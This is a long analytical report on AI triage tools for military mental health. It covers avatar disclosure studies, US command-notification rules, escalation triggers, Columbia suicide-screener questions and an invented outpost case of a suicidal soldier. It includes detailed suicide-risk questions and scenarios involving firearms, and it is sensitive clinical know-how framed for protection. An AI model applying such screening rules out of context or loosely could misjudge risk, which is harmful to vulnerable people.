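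In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues report an experiment that provides evidence on embarrassment. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist ads to talk with an on-screen avatar that asked about their lives and symptoms. They told some participants that a computer ran the avatar, and others that a person in the next room was operating it and could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether a person actually operated it.

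Participants who thought they were talking to a computer scored lower on fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6) and on managing the impression they made (56.3 against 59.8) than those who thought a person was in control. Whether a person was actually in control had no effect on either score. The difference in fear was modest, about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The paper reports 0.75, but its own test statistic does not support that figure.

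The experiment measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. A journal version later that year also reported differences in how participants appeared to observers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*. None of the participants had a commander who might read the transcript. The analysis excluded about 64 of the 239 participants because they believed the opposite of what the researchers had told them about who controlled the avatar. An army would still have to screen soldiers who did not believe its assurances.

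Lucas and colleagues then tested the avatar on 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Technical failures reduced the group to 24. Each soldier answered the same three questions about PTSD symptoms on the official form, on an anonymised computer form, and aloud to the avatar, whose recordings went only to the research team. Of 72 possible yes answers, the group gave 6 on the official form, 8 on the anonymised form and 19 to the avatar.

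However, the avatar's questions were easier to say yes to. On the form, the soldier had to say whether a horrifying experience had left him "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled" in the past month, while the avatar asked him to describe any recent times he had felt jumpy. The avatar had also chatted with him first, and two coders classified his spoken replies as yes or no.

A second study, of 126 people, most of them veterans, used the avatar's wording in both formats. The difference shrank and was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the avatar and 1.05 on the anonymised form, which amounts to about 20 more in total with the avatar. Nearly all the increase came from people with low scores on a longer PTSD questionnaire, who reported 0.53 symptoms to the avatar and 0.17 on the form. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the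 avatar may detect people who hide their symptoms on paper. The avatar may also have led people to mention ordinary bad nights, which the coders counted as symptoms. Nobody diagnosed the participants, so the study cannot show which explanation is right. Everyone also filled in the form first, which may have reminded them of symptoms they then reported to the avatar.

A thought experiment helps to separate the effect of talking to a machine from that of anonymity. A corporal answers the same questions from the same avatar twice, and forgets the first conversation before the second. The first time, he knows that nobody will see his answers, and the second time, he knows that they will go into his medical record. If he admits to nightmares both times, the machine is enough to make him open up. If he admits to them only the first time, he needs the secrecy, though the machine may also help.

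The National Guard study tested a recorded form, a private form and a private avatar, but not a recorded avatar, which an army would need in order to follow up on soldiers' answers. The gap between 8 and 19 yes answers suggests that the avatar, or its looser questions, increased disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity. But it is no evidence that soldiers would disclose as much to an avatar if their answers were recorded. An army could test this by randomly assigning returning soldiers to a recorded form or a recorded avatar with the same wording, and telling both groups truthfully where their answers go.

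Any advantage may also fade with continued use. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which patients who kept talking to an avatar became more likely to give answers that made them look good, while those using a text-based system became less likely to. A more lifelike avatar could make this worse, because people behave towards it as they would towards a person. Ozel and colleagues, who built Molhim, acknowledge that realism can encourage socially desirable answers.

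The fourth step is the hardest to combine with the others because a clinician cannot follow up an anonymous answer, such as one given in Molhim's private mode. In Chief Healthcare Executive, Lucas proposes a compromise in which the avatar privately tells the soldier that he is at risk, and he decides whether to seek help. In the brigade, a private tool would identify 272 soldiers with PTSD if they answered honestly. If half of them sought care, 136 would get it, the same number that the recorded tool identifies when concealment halves its sensitivity. The private tool would do worse for a suicidal soldier who tells nobody else.

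Quick access to a clinician could raise that half. Psychiatric News reports an earlier study by Warner in which more soldiers engaged with care when a mental health professional saw them straight after screening than when they were referred to a later appointment elsewhere. The clinician can work remotely, as BRAVE's therapists do, which can also spare soldiers the gossip.

### Who may learn what

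The US rules on command notification, which means telling a service member's commander about a mental health matter, start from a presumption of silence. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 6490.08* (2023), health care providers may not tell a commander that someone has voluntarily sought mental health care unless the person agrees or an exception applies. Providers must notify the commander in nine circumstances:

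- a serious risk of harm to self
- a serious risk of harm to others, including child abuse and domestic violence
- a serious risk to a specific military mission
- a sensitive post, such as work with nuclear weapons
- admission to or discharge from inpatient care
- an acute condition or treatment that impairs the person's ability to do assigned duties
- a need for treatment for substance misuse
- an evaluation that the commander ordered
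- other special circumstances, which a senior official has to judge case by case.

These exceptions cover much of what a triage tool is supposed to find. If a soldier needs an individual safety plan, the instruction advises the provider to assume that the commander needs to know. A combat stress reaction impairs function, so a provider who treats one will often have grounds to notify the commander, although a reaction that is not a disorder may not count as an acute "mental health condition".

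When an exception applies, the provider must disclose only the minimum necessary, but this generally includes the diagnosis, treatment, prognosis and recommended limits on duty. Only the commander, or someone the commander has named in writing, may receive the information. Under Canada's stricter rules, a commander normally learns which duties a member cannot perform and for how long, but not the diagnosis, unless the member consents.

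The Brandon Act gives US service members another way to reach a clinician. The law is named after Petty Officer Brandon Caserta, a sailor who died by suicide in 2018, according to the Military Health System's *Brandon Act*. A service member can ask a commander, or a supervisor of at least grade E-6 (a staff sergeant in the Army), for a mental health evaluation. The Military Health System's *U.S. Military Departments Implement Brandon Act to Improve Mental Health Support* (2023) explains that the member need not give a reason and that the supervisor must make the referral as soon as possible.

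On 27 July 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, replaced its 2013 instruction on mental health evaluations. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the new version incorporates the Brandon Act and standardises it across the services. The Act's route to an evaluation is confidential in a limited sense, since it begins with a conversation with a superior. The Military Health System notes that service members can still go directly to a provider without involving their unit.

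| Situation | What a US commander may learn |
|---|---|
| A soldier goes directly to a provider and no exception applies | Nothing from the provider |
| A soldier asks for a referral under the Brandon Act | That he asked and, on request, that the provider acknowledges the care. More only if an exception applies |
| An exception applies, such as a serious risk of suicide | The minimum necessary, usually including diagnosis and limits on duty |
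| A soldier confides in an AI tool outside a clinic | Unclear until the army sets a rule |

The last row is uncertain because the instruction sets rules for health care providers. A peer trainer who enters a comrade's symptoms into a laptop and the company that maintains the software are not providers. The clearest protection also covers care that a soldier seeks voluntarily, which may not include mandatory screening.

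Disclosure rules are looser for health information that doesn't concern mental health. According to a summary by Tripler Army Medical Center, providers may disclose it so that commanders can judge fitness for duty or carry out the mission. An army that treats a wristband's sleep data as "readiness" rather than mental health information could therefore give commanders data that the stricter mental health rule would have kept from them.

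### What AI adds to the record

A paper form records a few ticked boxes, while in a conversation a soldier may talk about his marriage, his drinking, an argument with his sergeant and what happened to a prisoner. Molhim has a private mode, but it also lets returning users build on earlier sessions, which requires storing some information from those sessions. The more a soldier says, the more likely he is to mention something that a provider would have to report. For example, a soldier who came for help with his sleep may end up disclosing violence at home.

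AI tools can also record signs that a soldier did not choose to disclose, such as his facial expressions or tone of voice. Molhim's developers do not base clinical judgments on its descriptions of facial expressions, but another army could choose to. Even a soldier who refuses to answer a question about fear cannot easily stop his voice from sounding flat. Inferring his condition from such signs might expose an illness he was concealing, or it might add a mistaken guess to his record without his ever seeing it.

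Logs can reveal a soldier's secret even when the software deletes the transcript. If a platoon shares one laptop and its log shows that a soldier used the screening program for 40 minutes at three in the morning, his sergeant can guess that he may be struggling. Removing names also gives limited protection, because anyone who was in the unit can recognise an account of a particular ambush.

Data collected to help a soldier could later count against him. Rakhilin and colleagues describe a US military programme, MITRE's MERIT, that analyses health data to predict who will enter the disability evaluation system within six months. That system assesses whether an ill or injured member can stay in the forces. A prediction could lead to earlier treatment, but it could also keep the soldier off a course or deployment. Rakhilin and colleagues do not report that any screening conversations feed this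 programme. Still, a soldier deciding what to tell a chatbot has to consider future as well as present uses of the data, including uses that current assurances cannot cover because nobody has thought of them yet.

Military rank weakens consent. If a sergeant says everybody will finish the screening before the weekend, a private who taps "I agree" has had little choice. In the National Guard study, no one in the unit declined to take part, while 31.5% of the soldiers Warner invited did not complete the anonymous survey. The Guard soldiers may have been interested, but unanimous agreement in a military unit is poor evidence that people felt free to refuse. A better test is whether a soldier can decline without his superiors finding out.

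### The commander's case and the clinician's

A commander has good reasons to want to know about a soldier's symptoms. He decides who stands guard alone at night with a loaded weapon, and he is accountable if a soldier shoots himself or a comrade. He can change a soldier's duties, move him to another room or ask a friend to stay with him, which a clinician 200 miles away cannot do. He may also know things the clinician doesn't, for example that the soldier has started giving away his belongings. DoD Instruction 6490.08 encourages commanders to share such information with the provider, and this does not require the provider to reveal anything in return.

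The case for clinicians keeping a soldier's answers confidential rests on how disclosure would affect other soldiers. If a platoon learns that one man lost his post because he answered honestly, the others will hide their symptoms. The Military Health System's *Department of Defense Works to Dispel Stigma of Seeking Mental Health Care* (2023) gives this as the reason for the confidentiality rules, saying that members should be able to seek care "without fear of command notification or professional penalty".

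In principle, confidentiality can even help commanders learn of more soldiers who pose a serious risk. Suppose that one in ten soldiers with PTSD in the brigade poses such a risk. If commanders see every positive result and half the soldiers with PTSD therefore conceal their symptoms, commanders receive 688 names, including about 14 soldiers with PTSD who pose a serious risk. If clinicians report only serious risks and soldiers answer honestly, the tool finds 272 cases and commanders learn of about 27 such soldiers, without having to sort through hundreds of other names.

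Confidentiality does not apply to the soldiers at serious risk, which weakens this calculation. A soldier with a suicide plan who knows that his commander will be told may still say nothing, however well the rule protects everyone else. The argument for confidentiality is therefore strongest for nightmares, grief and moderate depression, where early care can help and nobody is in immediate danger. When a soldier has a suicide plan and a rifle, the argument for telling the commander is stronger, and the army has to accept that its rule will keep some soldiers from speaking.

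### What soldiers should know before they answer

Before its first question, a triage tool should display a notice explaining who will see soldiers' answers, how long the army will keep them and what would oblige someone to break confidentiality. For example, the notice could state that a clinician will see their scores, that their commander will not, and that a plan to kill themselves or someone else will go to the clinician at once and probably to the commander. A general assurance such as "We take your privacy seriously" gives soldiers none of this information. Soldiers can also learn from a specific notice what to hide, but leaving out the exceptions would probably catch them unawares only until the first one told his friends.

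The army should keep as little screening data as possible. For most soldiers, the score, the date and any action taken would be enough, and the system could delete the audio, images and transcript after a clinician has reviewed the case. But investigators may need the conversation to find out why the tool missed a suicidal soldier. A sealed copy, stored outside the personnel system and deleted on a fixed date, would let them check without leaving a permanent record of everything the soldier said.

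The army should also bar the use of screening data in discipline and promotion, and the ban should cover contractors and any model trained on the data. Otherwise, a promotion board that never sees a soldier's answers could still see a "readiness" score that depends on them. The army should report average scores only for groups above a minimum size, since a commander who receives the average for a four-man team can often guess whose answers raised it. The army could still restrict a soldier's duties for safety, but a soldier who hands in his rifle should learn at the same time who will review the decision, when, and what he has to do to get the rifle back.

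## When a case must go to a clinician

Honest answers to a screening tool make a soldier safer only if someone competent acts on them in time. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more clinical competence within a set time. It is different from advising the soldier to seek help, notifying the soldier's commander or evacuating the soldier, though a single case can involve all four.

When Molhim encourages a suicidal soldier to contact emergency services, the soldier still has to make the call. Escalation instead makes a named clinician responsible for reaching him by a deadline. It is separate from command notification, which informs his superior, and evacuation, which moves him. A psychologist can complete the escalation by assessing him over the radio, but evacuating him to a base where no clinician expects him does not complete it.

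### Triggers and time limits

A mandatory trigger is a finding that sends the case to a clinician whatever the score. Other triggers allow more time. Parts of such a scheme already exist. The Columbia screener provides tested questions about suicide, and US law lets a soldier ask for an evaluation. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* (Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital clinic in Ontario where patients whom the software cannot classify are booked to see a psychiatrist within a month. The rest of the table is a proposal, and an army with stricter emergency orders should keep them.

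| Trigger | Reason | Recipient | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide plan or intent, or an attempt or preparations in the past three months | Death can follow within minutes | On-call clinician | Someone stays with him at once; clinician within an hour | Published questions (Columbia screener); proposed limit |
| Psychosis | He cannot judge what is safe | Medic and on-call clinician | As above | Proposal |
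| Threat to others | Other people may die | On-call clinician | As above | Published definition of an emergency (U.S. Navy); proposed limit |
| Confusion or possible head injury | Brain injury can look like stress | Medic, then a doctor | Medic at once; doctor within an hour | Published advice to check for injury (Ranger Medic Handbook); proposed limit |
| Score above the threshold | A disorder is likely enough to justify assessment | Behavioural health staff | Two weeks | Published cut-offs; proposed limit |
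| No recovery after 72 hours | It may be more than a passing reaction | Behavioural health staff | One further day | Published advice (Lowery-Gionta and colleagues); proposed limit |
| Tool uncertain, or tool and human disagree | At least one of them lacks something | Clinician | Same day | In use for uncertain cases, with a one-month limit (Stephenson and colleagues); otherwise a proposal |
| The soldier asks | He may know more than he has said | Clinician | As soon as possible | US law (Brandon Act) |
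| No answer, or a lost connection | Silence may mean danger | Nearest medic or comrade | Ten minutes if a safety question is open | Proposal |

Threats to others need a written rule for escalation because language models handle them badly. Xiong and colleagues found that most of the models they tested frequently classified violent thoughts as no crisis, and that models specialised for mental health tended to underestimate how severe a risk was. A confused service member goes to the medic first because the cause may be a head wound, which a psychologist cannot examine over video.

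The uncertainty trigger works only if the tool's stated confidence predicts its accuracy. In the Ontario clinic it apparently did. The software gave its top suggestion a probability above 40% in 65% of cases, and it was right in more than 90% of those. Since it matched the psychiatrist in 71% of cases overall, it was right in at most about 37% of the rest, which are the cases to send to a human. These figures come from a preliminary analysis and seem to concern the choice of therapy programme, not urgency. The trigger would have been useless with the chatbots in the psychiatric triage study, which were confident even when they missed emergencies. An army should check whether its tool's confidence predicts accuracy before relying on this trigger.

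Disagreement between the tool and the human is a more robust signal, since it doesn't depend on the tool's estimate of its own reliability. The more urgent of the two judgements should stand until a clinician has looked at the case.

Designers can easily overlook a soldier's failure to answer. Ozel and colleagues let a soldier end a Molhim session at any point, after which the avatar acknowledges the request and closes politely. This is considerate in most sessions, but a soldier who ends the session when the avatar asks whether he is safe has not answered the most important question, and somebody should go and find him.

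### The Columbia screener, question by question

The Columbia screener comes closest to being a ready-made escalation rule. US military behavioural health clinics already have the scale in their patient-tracking software, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*. The Columbia Lighthouse Project, which publishes the scale, says "anyone can ask" its questions, so a comrade or medic can use it.

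The first four questions and the branching appear in the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen with Triage Points for Primary Care* (2026), and the last two in its *C-SSRS Screener with triage points* (2026). Questions 1 to 5 cover the past month:

1. Has he wished he were dead, or wished he could fall asleep and not wake up? A yes to this alone is conventionally low risk.
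2. Has he had any thoughts of killing himself? A yes is also low risk by itself, but it opens questions 3 to 5. After a no, the questioner skips to question 6.
3. Has he been thinking about how he might do it? A yes makes the risk moderate.
4. Has he had some intention of acting on these thoughts? A yes makes it high.
5. Has he started to work out the details, and did he intend to carry out the plan? A yes makes it high.
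6. Has he ever done, started or prepared anything to end his life? If so, was it within the past three months? A recent yes belongs with the high risks, and an older one should count as at least moderate.

Written as a rule, this becomes:

high = yes to 4, or yes to 5, or yes to 6 within three months

moderate = not high, and yes to 3 or an older yes to 6

low = neither of these, and yes to 1 or 2

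The most serious yes answer sets the level. The rule does not add or average answers, so reassuring ones cannot lower it. Specialist Miller, the fictional infantryman, would answer yes to questions 1 and 2, judging by what he told his interviewer. The questioner would then have to ask him about method, intent and plan. His later "never" on a written questionnaire would not cancel those yes answers or the need for the follow-up questions.

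If Miller answered no to the other four questions, he would be rated low risk, an uncomfortable label for a man who has thought seriously about suicide and carries a rifle all day. In *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025) examined which answers in veterans' risk evaluations were associated with later suicide. Suicidal thoughts, access to a firearm, direct preparations and seeking lethal means were all associated with a higher risk within 30 days, according to U.S. Medicine's *Small Set of Risk Factors Identified for Subsequent Veteran Suicide*. Everyone in a deployed unit has access to a firearm, so this factor cannot distinguish one soldier from another. A reasonable adaptation would send any armed soldier who answers yes to question 2 to a clinician the same day.

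Question 6 also needs care in the military. The screener's examples of preparation include obtaining a gun, giving away valuables and writing a will, but soldiers routinely receive guns, and many write wills before they deploy. The question covers only things done in order to end one's life, so a will that the unit's paperwork required should be recorded as a no. Software that searched a conversation for the word "will" would wrongly count it as a yes, which is a reason to ask the question in its published wording and record the answer. If the soldier says "not really", the tool should record the question as unanswered, and a person should ask again.

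A soldier who answers no to question 2, about thoughts of killing himself, is not asked questions 3 to 5, so only question 6 can still identify him as at risk. Someone who plans to stand up under fire and let the enemy kill him may sincerely answer no to question 2 because he doesn't think of this as "killing himself".

A yes is still informative. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* summarises the US veterans' and defence departments' guideline on suicide risk. In the general population, a yes to any suicidal thoughts in the past month, or to any past preparation or attempt, multiplied the odds of suicidality by more than ten (a likelihood ratio above 10). If this held for attempts in the hypothetical brigade, where 0.5% of soldiers attempt suicide in a year, a yes would raise a soldier's risk to about 5%. The guideline says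 the Columbia scale may be the most useful screening tool, but finds insufficient evidence to recommend for or against screening programmes for suicide risk.

### Who acts on an alert

The Ontario clinic's system escalates cases to clinicians, unlike Molhim, whose published design alerts none. Patients on a waiting list describe their problems by typing or speaking, and fill in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and suicide risk. If the answers indicate high risk, the system alerts a psychiatrist and a nurse, who contact the patient. In addition to this contact, the system gives the patient crisis resources and directs them to the emergency department.

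In a trial with 101 patients, the system flagged all three whom the clinical team considered high risk. With only three such cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 29%, and the researchers had already directed people in an emergency elsewhere. The system did worse at rating severity. Of the 18 patients whom the psychiatrist rated severe, it rated 12 as moderate, which meant an appointment within three months instead of one. This comparison rests on one psychiatrist's judgement, and staff of the company that makes the system co-wrote the study. Still, if the emergency alert had depended on the severity rating, a tendency to rate people too low could have prevented the alert.

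A different approach, from Polish engineers, takes the decision away from the language model altogether. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, automate the work of nurses who handle general medical calls from adults. The nurses follow commercial guidelines, each a list of yes-or-no questions arranged from the most urgent level of care to the least. The software works in four steps:

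1. A language model extracts the patient's age, sex and main complaint from the nurse's intake note.
2. The software narrows 314 guidelines to a shortlist, and the model picks one.
3. The model answers every question in that guideline, true or false, from what the note contains.
4. A fixed rule goes down the list from the most urgent level and stops at the first "true". That question determines where the patient goes.

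One question is about vomit that contains blood, with an exception for a few red streaks on a single occasion. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer can see which question decided it and whether the model misread the note or the guideline was at fault. As in the Columbia screener, the most urgent positive finding determines the outcome.

On 566 invented cases, the full system chose the right level of care 95% of the time. The same language model, GPT-5.2, managed 47% when it simply received the note and the list of possible answers:

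| | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with the guideline's text in its prompt | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Model answers questions, fixed rule decides | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the gain comes from giving the model the right guideline. The fixed rule adds five points and makes the result more consistent and easier to check. In ten runs over 50 of the cases, scored on a coarser scale of urgency, the full system got 47 cases right every time, and there was no case it got wrong in all ten runs. The model alone got 12 cases wrong in all ten runs, so asking it again would not have helped with those.

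The test overstates the system's accuracy, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The guidelines' publisher wrote the cases, each to test a particular question in a particular guideline. Accuracy fell to 41% and 58% on two sets of cases from other researchers. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked the detail the guidelines require, and that a nurse would have had to ask a further question.

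The system treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent, a weakness that matters most for psychological triage. Suppose a peer trainer who hasn't asked about suicide types, "Not sleeping, snapping at everyone, best friend killed on Tuesday." Every question about suicide comes out false, and the rule moves down to a routine level of care. A military version would need three answers: yes, no and not asked. A mandatory trigger marked "not asked" should prompt someone to ask, and the case should go to a clinician if nobody gets an answer. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version with an explicit unknown state, which would request clarification or defer to a nurse.

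The choice of guideline is another weak point. If the model chooses the insomnia guideline for the grieving soldier, the questions about suicide may never come up. Every session should therefore check for the mandatory triggers, whatever the complaint.

### How a weighted index can bury a suicide risk

Many triage tools combine several inputs into one number. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, propose an index of this kind for clinics where senior therapists supervise trainees. It ranks recorded therapy sessions by how soon a supervisor should look at them:

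urgency = (0.40 × R + 0.35 × S + 0.25 × (1 − E)) × (1 + V)

R is the patient's risk, S is the severity of symptoms and E is the therapist's experience, each from 0 to 1. V measures how sharply the mood of the conversation swings. Cases with a result above 0.7 get immediate review, those from 0.4 to 0.7 get priority within the current round of supervision, and those below 0.4 are routine.

Risk has a weight of 0.40, so even the maximum risk contributes only 0.40 towards the 0.7 needed for an immediate alert. The other inputs have to supply the rest:

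| Patient and therapist | R | S | E | V | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, severe symptoms, novice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.875 | Immediate |
| Same patient, highly experienced therapist | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.675 | Priority |
| Maximum risk, no other symptoms, complete novice | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.650 | Priority |
| Very high risk, few symptoms, highly experienced therapist | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.398 | Routine |

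The patient in the last row is almost certainly in danger but would wait for a routine review. He resembles a soldier who has made up his mind, sleeps well and talks calmly. His calm also lowers V, though V hardly matters in practice because it never exceeded 0.02 in the recorded interviews that Sharma and colleagues used to test the index.

Including the therapist's experience makes sense for the index's original purpose, because a novice with a suicidal patient needs a supervisor sooner than an experienced therapist does. But that experience does not indicate how soon the patient needs care. If an army used the formula with the medic's experience as E, it would rate soldiers as less urgent because their medic was more experienced.

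In Sharma and colleagues' design, any session that reveals suicidal thoughts or abuse bypasses the formula and the queue and triggers an immediate alert. This is the right structure, but it depends on the software detecting the suicidal thoughts, and in the test it identified risk correctly in only 14 of 22 sessions (63.6%). The test also derived both R and S from the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, so the number labelled "risk" held no direct information about suicide.

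Better weights would not solve the problem, because risk can trigger an alert on its own only when its weight w multiplied by its score R exceeds the alert threshold t. With a threshold of 0.7 and a risk score of 0.8, w would have to be above 0.875, which leaves little weight for the other inputs. It is simpler to apply the mandatory triggers first and use an index only to order the remaining cases.

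### Who may overrule a trigger

Anyone should be able to escalate a case against the tool's advice, including the soldier, a comrade, the medic and the commander. Only a clinician should be able to override a mandatory trigger. In Train the Trainers, by contrast, the peer trainer makes the final decision on whether to escalate.

A peer trainer can add cases but cannot cancel mandatory triggers, because wrongly cancelling a trigger can do more harm than making an unnecessary call. The cost formula for thresholds also weighs mistakes by their consequences. Suppose mandatory triggers produce 20 cases in a month, four of them real emergencies, and the trainer correctly judges 80% of the emergencies and 80% of the false alarms. If he could cancel triggers, he would remove about 13 of the 16 false alarms and save a clinician just over four hours, at 20 minutes a call. But in about six months out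 of ten, he would also cancel at least one real emergency. If he can only add cases, his worst mistake is an unnecessary call.

The peer trainer's closeness to the soldier is also a reason to let him escalate a case, since he may notice that a friend has stopped eating when no questionnaire has picked it up. But the same friendship makes it hard for him to insist on a referral when the soldier begs him to keep quiet or the platoon is short of men for the night's patrol. A commander faces even stronger pressure of this kind, so he shouldn't be able to close the case, though he keeps his authority over duties and transport.

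Peer trainers are sometimes right that a trigger is a false alarm. For example, a soldier says he'll shoot himself if the cook serves rice again, and the software transcribes it and sets off the trigger. Under the asymmetry rule, the peer trainer explains this to a clinician, who can cancel the trigger in two minutes and note the reason. The rule is much more disruptive when no clinician is in reach, since a healthy soldier could then spend a day without his rifle because of a joke. An army can limit this by letting more people cancel triggers, such as the battalion's doctor or physician assistant. Letting anyone present do so would remove the protection where the tool has the least supervision.

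### The load on clinics and aircraft

Critics of mandatory triggers expect them to overwhelm clinics. The two licensed officers in the hypothetical brigade of 4,000 have about 80 hours a month for assessments, enough for 107 full ones. If 1% of the soldiers set off a mandatory trigger each month, the 40 calls would take about 13 hours and displace about 18 full assessments, a real but bearable loss. At 6%, the calls would take up all 80 hours. Nobody can predict the rate for a particular unit, so an army should count the triggers in a pilot before it promises anyone a clinician within an hour.

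Deadlines fail when too few clinicians are available to meet them. The Ontario programme aimed to have a psychiatrist see severe and inconclusive cases within a month, but patients waited 6.7 weeks on average, even though only 101 people had completed the intake. A missed deadline should trigger an alert to someone who can find another clinician.

The criteria for escalating a case to a clinician matter as much as how many people respond. Chatbots often overstate urgency, so an army that escalated every case they rated an emergency would overwhelm its clinics. Using a short list of specific findings, such as a stated suicide plan or a recent attempt, would produce fewer alarms, and a clinician could check each one quickly.

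When a case meets a trigger for escalation, a clinician must talk to the soldier, but whether to evacuate him is a separate decision. This partly answers the concern about needless evacuations, which can themselves do harm. It also gives soldiers less reason to set off a trigger in the hope of being sent home. The concern is stronger at a post without communications, where the only way to reach a clinician may be by vehicle on a dangerous road. There, the commander has to weigh the risk of the journey against the risk of waiting, and the unit needs a way to keep the soldier safe in the meantime.

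### An outpost with no connection

The following case is invented, and its timings follow the proposed limits in the table of triggers. Eighteen soldiers hold a hilltop post, and jamming has blocked their link to the brigade since the previous morning. Private Dunn's closest friend died four days ago. At 02:10, with his rifle across his knees, Dunn tells Corporal Reyes that he has worked out how to kill himself and means to do it before his next watch. Reyes is a peer trainer and has a laptop with advisory software that works offline.

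Dunn has just answered yes to question 5, which requires the same response whatever the score, so Reyes leaves the laptop shut for the first minute. Reyes stays beside him, asks him for the rifle, and sends another soldier for the medic, Sergeant Hale. If Dunn refuses to hand it over, Reyes keeps him talking while the others move out of the line of fire.

In the first hour, Hale removes Dunn's other weapons and any medicines he could misuse. She checks for a head injury, drugs, heat illness and low blood sugar, asks when he last slept, and goes through the rest of the Columbia questions. The lieutenant takes Dunn off the watch list and assigns someone to stay with him. Reyes enters his observations. The software returns "moderate" and suggests rest, but the trigger stays open. Meanwhile, the radio operator tries every route to a clinician, including a relay through the next post. The message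 leaves out Dunn's name because others may be listening. When the hour ends at 03:10, no one has replied. The lieutenant gives a written copy of the message to the patrol that leaves at dawn and asks for the earliest safe transport.

Dunn sleeps for four hours, and at 08:00 he says he feels stupid and wants his rifle back. Hale uses the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Frequent Screener* (2026), a version for repeat checks that starts at question 2 and covers only the time since the last contact. Dunn answers no to every question. A tool that used only the latest answers would show no risk, although he described a plan six hours earlier. He may have improved or learned what to say. Hale can record the improvement but cannot close the case, and Dunn stays accompanied and unarmed. If the enemy attacks the post, he stays beside her and helps with the wounded.

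At 14:20 the link comes back, and Hale sends a handover note to the brigade psychologist:

- **Said:** at 02:10, that he had worked out how to kill himself and meant to do it before his next watch.
- **Columbia answers:** at 02:35, yes to 1 to 5, no to 6. At 08:00, no to 2 and 6, so 3 to 5 not asked.
- **Found:** friend killed four days ago. Awake for about 40 hours before the conversation. Knows where he is and what day it is. No sign of head injury.
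- **Done:** rifle and other weapons with the lieutenant. Never alone since 02:10. No medication given.
- **Software:** "moderate", advised rest. Reyes and Hale disagree.
- **Limits:** no flights. Convoy due tomorrow at 06:00.
- **Needed:** a call by 14:50, and decisions on weapons, company and whether he leaves with the convoy.

The handover summary that Yarlagadda and colleagues designed for Train the Trainers covers findings, observed behaviour, actions taken and constraints. Hale's note adds Dunn's own account of his plan, the questions nobody has asked, where the weapons are, the disagreement with the software and a request with a deadline. It also separates the clinical facts from the lack of flights. If software drafts such a note, the medic has to check it against her own record before sending it.

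The psychologist confirms that she has received the note by calling Hale, repeating the plan and the state of the weapons, and saying what she will do next and when. An automatic delivery receipt would prove only that the note had reached a device. Hale remains responsible for Dunn until that call. If it has not come by 14:50, Hale sends the note to the next clinician on a list that the brigade drew up before the deployment. Only one clinician at a time should be responsible for the case, because two people who receive the same alert can each assume that the other has responded.

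The psychologist then speaks to Dunn alone. She decides that he should stay unarmed, have someone with him overnight, and leave with the convoy. She phones the field hospital herself to get the name of the clinician who will meet him.

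## What human supervision requires

In the invented outpost case, the software rated a suicidal soldier "moderate" and advised rest. The error did no harm because Corporal Reyes and Sergeant Hale stayed with him, took his weapons and told the psychologist that they disagreed with the software. A supervisor is someone who reviews a tool's output and has the authority to act against it. Hale did this well, but in experiments real clinicians accept wrong advice from software surprisingly often.

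### Approving, watching and auditing

The strictest form of supervision is approval, in which nothing happens until the supervisor agrees. At the Ontario clinic, a psychiatrist confirmed each of the software's recommendations before the patient heard about it (Knyahnytskyi, Eadie and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions and insights*). In a survey that 45 of the 101 patients answered, respondents stressed the importance of human oversight and liked getting care faster. But at five minutes per soldier, reviewing the hypothetical brigade of 4,000 would take 333 hours. The brigade's two licensed officers, with about 80 hours a month between them, would need more than four months.

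A supervisor can also watch sessions live and interrupt. One nurse might follow six soldiers' conversations and take over when an answer worries her. This takes fewer hours than approval, but she has to notice the worrying answer while five other conversations continue.

Auditing means examining cases afterwards, usually a sample. An audit may come too late to help the soldier whose case went wrong, but it can cover soldiers whom nobody had reason to check.

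All three forms depend on the same conditions. Suppose a soldier says, "I wouldn't do it while my kids are small," and the software's summary reads "denies intent to self-harm, advise rest". To catch this error, a supervisor needs the competence to recognise a conditional answer and ask what would change it. He needs access to the soldier, or at least to the soldier's exact words, because the summary looks harmless and even a psychiatrist who read nothing else would probably approve it. He needs the time to ask and the authority to act on the reply. He also has to be independent of the tool, so that he forms his own view, and of command pressure, so that he gains nothing by keeping the soldier on duty.

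### Does a human decision contain the tool's errors?

Having a human make the final decision, as the peer trainer does in Train the Trainers, prevents the software from acting alone. It contains the software's errors only if that person looks at the cases where they occur, recognises them, judges independently and can act in time. Developers often cite the human's final decision in response to worries about errors, but AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that the assumption that people review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true".

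Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its failure to flag a problem, without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them. Under-triage often produces errors of omission. If a tool clears a suicidal soldier and shows the supervisor only flagged cases, the supervisor never sees that soldier's case, and no human makes the final decision about it.

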